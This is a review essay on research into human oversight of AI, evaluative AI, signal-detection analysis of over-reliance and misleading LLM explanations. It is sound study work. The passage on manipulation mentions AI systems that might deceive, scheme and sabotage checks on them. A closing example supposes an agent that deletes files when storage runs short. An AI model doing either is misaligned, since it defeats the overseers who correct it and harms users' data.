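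The income task also gave people little to explore. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there are no further hypotheses to compare. Kornowicz's AI was wrong in 25% of cases rather than 50%, which is close to the rough break-even point where neither design would have much of an advantage. Even allowing for these limits, the results count against Miller's broader prediction, because a tool that helps only when people are made to look at the evidence, or when the AI is poor, is less useful than the one he proposed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a later experiment by Michaela Benk and Miller, also found no significant difference in accuracy, but did find that recommendations changed how much evidence people required.

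Lay people answering short questions online are not the users Miller had in mind. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 21 people do a more open-ended task, adjusting an investment portfolio, with two assistants based on a language model. One recommended funds to buy. The other asked users to write out their own plan and then inserted comments on their reasoning. Participants made slightly better portfolios with the comments, but the recommendations took less mental effort and gave them more new ideas. They were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

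### What clinicians wanted to see

Medicine is closer to the setting Miller described. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) extended the weight of evidence to photographs of skin lesions. Its tool finds features in the image that a person would recognise and calculates their weight for each diagnosis the user selects. The closest look at how doctors respond to this kind of support comes from a Norwegian hospital that was testing a different system.

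*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a development team as it built a tool to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the tool with nine infants. The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, but when asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed. So the team showed them only the prediction and waited for questions.

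For the first infant, the AI agreed with the clinicians and they shrugged. They were slightly worried about the second, but the AI predicted a 1% risk. One of them asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" She wanted to know whether the model's reasoning matched hers. The developers later watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same thing. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so the clinicians could replay the parts the AI had rated as risky.

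The graph was most useful when the AI and the clinicians disagreed. For the eighth infant, the AI predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. The same clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

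Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for evaluative AI, because the clinicians used the graph to test the prediction against their own judgement. But the finding supports only part of Miller's proposal. The system still gave an overall risk score, and it offered no separate evidence for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians also saw its output only after they had decided on further treatment. This condition of the trial was meant to protect the infants, but it also acted as a form of cognitive forcing.

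The study also does not show that the tool improved anyone's decisions. It covered nine infants, and clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old. The graph showed when the model had found a higher risk, but not why. When the clinicians replayed one of these higher-risk periods for the third infant, they noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. The model may have been responding to the fist, or the clinicians may have supplied their own reason for a score that had a different cause. In the second case, any trust they gained from linking the fist to the score would be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

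## Human oversight and misleading explanations, 2025–2026

In human oversight, people check an AI system's outputs or actions and can catch and correct its errors, whereas the Norwegian clinicians used an AI to test their own judgement of an infant. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In 2025 Miller helped organise a week-long seminar on the subject in Germany, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. He and Liz Sonenberg gave a talk there on earlier research into imperfect automation, and argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI are not new.

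### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse error detection using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. An overseer needs enough sensitivity to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a suitable threshold for how much evidence to require before calling an output wrong. Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to define what counts as an error.

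Suppose an overseer flags the outputs they think are wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs they flag. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs they flag by mistake. Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity (d') and the evidence threshold (c) are then:

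d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d' of zero. A high c means the person flags an output only on strong evidence, and a negative c means they flag readily. Letting a wrong output through is over-reliance, and flagging a right one, a false alarm, is under-reliance.

For example, an overseer who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones has a d' of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. If c, the threshold for flagging, falls by 0.34 and d' stays the same, hits rise to 72% and false alarms to 31%. When half the outputs are wrong, accuracy rises only from 70% to about 71%. But errors are usually rarer than that. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, lowering the threshold catches 12 more errors and adds about 97 false alarms. That is a good trade if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to check, but a bad one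 if false alarms do much more harm than missed errors.

Miller is one of three lead authors on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a broader framework that grew out of the seminar. In it, Gaube, Langer and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, asking whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority and practical means to step in. Without these, they are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. The researchers include explanations among the things that may help, but warn that they don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention, citing Miller's 2023 paper among others.

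### Do recommendations lower the threshold?

Benk and Miller used the theory to look for effects that measuring accuracy alone would miss. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles contained words that suggested false themes. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group worked alone, and the other four had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

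Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The evidence threshold did:

| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with other interpretations to explore | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and those who also got an explanation needed the least. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias" because two groups can be equally accurate and still make different kinds of mistakes. They compare the task to forensic work, where a lower threshold for evidence would mean more false accusations. They conclude that designers should help overseers keep a stable threshold of their own.

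The shifts are real, but they may not be harmful. The model's baseline c was 1.16, which is very cautious. If d' was 1.09, as in the earlier example, a person with that threshold would spot only 27% of the real themes and wrongly report 4% of the false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise those figures to 39% and 9%, and would raise accuracy from 61% to 65% if real and false themes were equally common. People who had recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the practice puzzles and the test. Benk and Miller see the recommendation as a moving anchor, but feedback during practice may also have taught people that they were missing too many themes.

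The result for the hypothesis-driven design is also uncertain. Its estimated shift is −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.21 to +0.03. That range includes both zero and −0.19, the shift that recommendations produced. The data distinguish the hypothesis-driven design fairly clearly from a recommendation with an explanation, but not from a recommendation alone.

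Benk and Miller say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about this kind of puzzle than others. Those who knew more had better sensitivity but similar thresholds. This is a reason to run the test on experts such as forensic analysts or radiologists, but it doesn't show that they are as susceptible as novices.

The experiment also measured oversight only indirectly, because a "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not catching a mistake by the AI. Someone who became more inclined to see themes would accept more of the AI's false "yes" answers but reject more of its false "no" answers. To measure oversight directly, researchers would have to treat the AI's errors as the signal.

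### Explanations that are easy to believe

Language models have made this measurement more urgent, because they can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. According to the thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, fluent language strongly affects how credible people find an explanation, even when it is unfaithful.

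The University of Queensland lists two 2026 papers in which Miller addresses over-reliance of this kind. In *Easy to Read, Easy to Trust*, for a conference held in September, Bing Tuo, Miller and Gianluca Demartini study hate speech moderation. According to the title, over-reliance there comes from "processing fluency", the ease with which people take in an explanation. This goes beyond Miller's 2023 objection to one-sided explanations, because people could place too much trust in easily read text even when it gives the evidence for and against.

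In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

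None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. More persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, and the extreme version seemed to put some people off. Marusich and colleagues also analysed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a plain, well-written explanation is enough to make people less discerning, much as explanations with no content had been enough to win trust in 2019.

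Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a remedy close to Miller's. They gave school leavers science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

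The last two columns below come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates, counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit. A higher c means people needed more evidence before calling an answer wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
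| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The one-sided argument raised over-reliance by about four percentage points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven. The threshold figures fit Miller's account. An argument for the answer made people less willing to call it wrong, while arguments on both sides barely changed the threshold and improved sensitivity.

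However, Palod and colleagues claim more than their data support. They say that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full reasoning did about as well on sensitivity, and the two groups were equally accurate. They also say that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the group given no explanation did worst by that measure, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. With only 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

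An overseer's feeling of having understood an output is a poor guide to whether it is right. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other explanation, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

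### Better decisions without better error detection

An explanation can improve decisions overall without improving oversight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They measured "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that were correct, and explanations raised this share by about three percentage points.

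When the AI was right, explanations increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share who overrode it went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The overall improvement came from people accepting more good advice, which made up three-quarters of the advice they received. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same rates would have produced a gain of only about one point. This result might satisfy a company that wants better prices, but an overseer's job is to catch the bad advice.

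Mishra and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. This resembles what Miller recommends, because it breaks the verdict into parts and lets people see conflicting evidence. But people overrode 35.8% of the AI's errors instead of 41.9%. When the two assessments agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the assessments disagreed, people's decisions did not change. Agreement between the assessments made the AI's mistakes look better supported, as the deceptive evidence did in the house-price experiment.

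### Debate between AI systems

A second AI could counter one-sided explanations by arguing the other side. Miller's other 2026 paper on over-reliance, *Countering the Risks of AI Overreliance*, written with Tuo, Brydon Wang and Demartini, proposes debate among several AI agents to support people making legal decisions. Law is a natural place to try this because, as Johnson, Bilgin and Licato point out in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, language models can write fluent legal analysis while misapplying the rules, and non-specialists may find it persuasive.

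The closest detailed evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences written by a language model. A second AI helped them, and the researchers varied how much of its output people saw. The most revealing results come from 280 sentences on which the second AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

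In the debate version, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They over-relied less than people who saw a single argument with its verdict, but they did no better than people working without help, even when the second AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored it. The debate was a single exchange with no replies, so a longer legal debate might work differently. A non-specialist may also have no way to choose between two confident, fluent arguments.

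Evidence without a verdict did help. People who saw only search results and quotations from web pages judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly when the second AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse than those without help when it was wrong. These results are some of the best support for Miller's proposal, and they come from a realistic oversight task. But the benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at checking facts by themselves. In that round, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall.

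### Persuasion and deliberate manipulation

In most of these experiments, the model gave an answer and then made the best case it could for that answer. Nobody was trying to deceive the participants about the right answer, but the model's case misled them when its answer was wrong. Marusich and colleagues describe their explanations as "good-faith" because even the extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, defended the model's actual prediction.

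An explanation is manipulative when it is designed to lead people to a conclusion regardless of whether that conclusion is true. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The deception could come from a company, an attacker or, in time, the system itself. Jain and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might learn to scheme and sabotage checks on them.

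Unintentionally misleading explanations and manipulative ones need different remedies. A designer can reduce unintended misleading by adding the case against an answer or by removing the AI's verdict. Neither is much protection against a manipulative system that also supplies the evidence, since it could present a strong case for the answer it is promoting and a weak case against it. Miller's 2023 proposal assumes that the model's evidence may be mistaken but isn't meant to mislead. An overseer who can't assume this needs evidence that the system doesn't control. The DeepMind fact-checker offered limited protection by guaranteeing that its quotations matched the named web pages word for word, though the AI still chose which passages to quote.

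### Checking an answer that has to be visible

Miller's main remedy for over-reliance was to stop giving people an answer to follow. Overseers need the answer, because their job is to check it. If a moderation system has removed a post, or a diagnostic system has cleared a scan, hiding that decision means the overseer has to redo the task. Overseers could record their own judgement first and then compare it with the system's, as the Norwegian clinicians did. But that takes as much work as having no AI, and they still have to decide what to do when the two disagree.

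A more promising adaptation is to treat "this output is wrong" as the hypothesis. The output stays visible, and a separate tool supplies evidence for and against the hypothesis without giving a verdict. The DeepMind experiment worked this way. People could always see the sentence they were checking, and in the most successful version the researchers hid only the second AI's opinion of it. The arguments for and against an exam answer followed a similar pattern. Miller has not set out this version, and it gives up part of what he wanted, because the overseer starts from the system's answer instead of their own hypothesis. If seeing an answer changes how much evidence people require, that effect would remain.

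### When an AI acts too often to check

Miller recommended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. But AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments, act faster than anyone can properly review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users facing repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

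Evaluative AI would lengthen the queue of actions awaiting human review. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven design and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. At those speeds, checking 1,000 actions would take about 13.5 hours instead of 8, and an agent's actions may be harder to judge than a word puzzle.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt users at a few well-chosen points, and employers to rotate overseers and protect their skills. Gaube and colleagues, including Miller, accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI agents interact. Such systems may also need limits, set before use, on what the agents can do. Under the framework, people also do slower work, such as reviewing records over days or weeks and having a system retrained or redesigned.

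Miller's method suits that slower work better. An investigator who suspects that an agent deletes files whenever it runs short of storage could check its records for evidence for and against that idea, then consider other causes. This could prevent the next deletion, but the files whose deletion prompted the investigation would already be gone.
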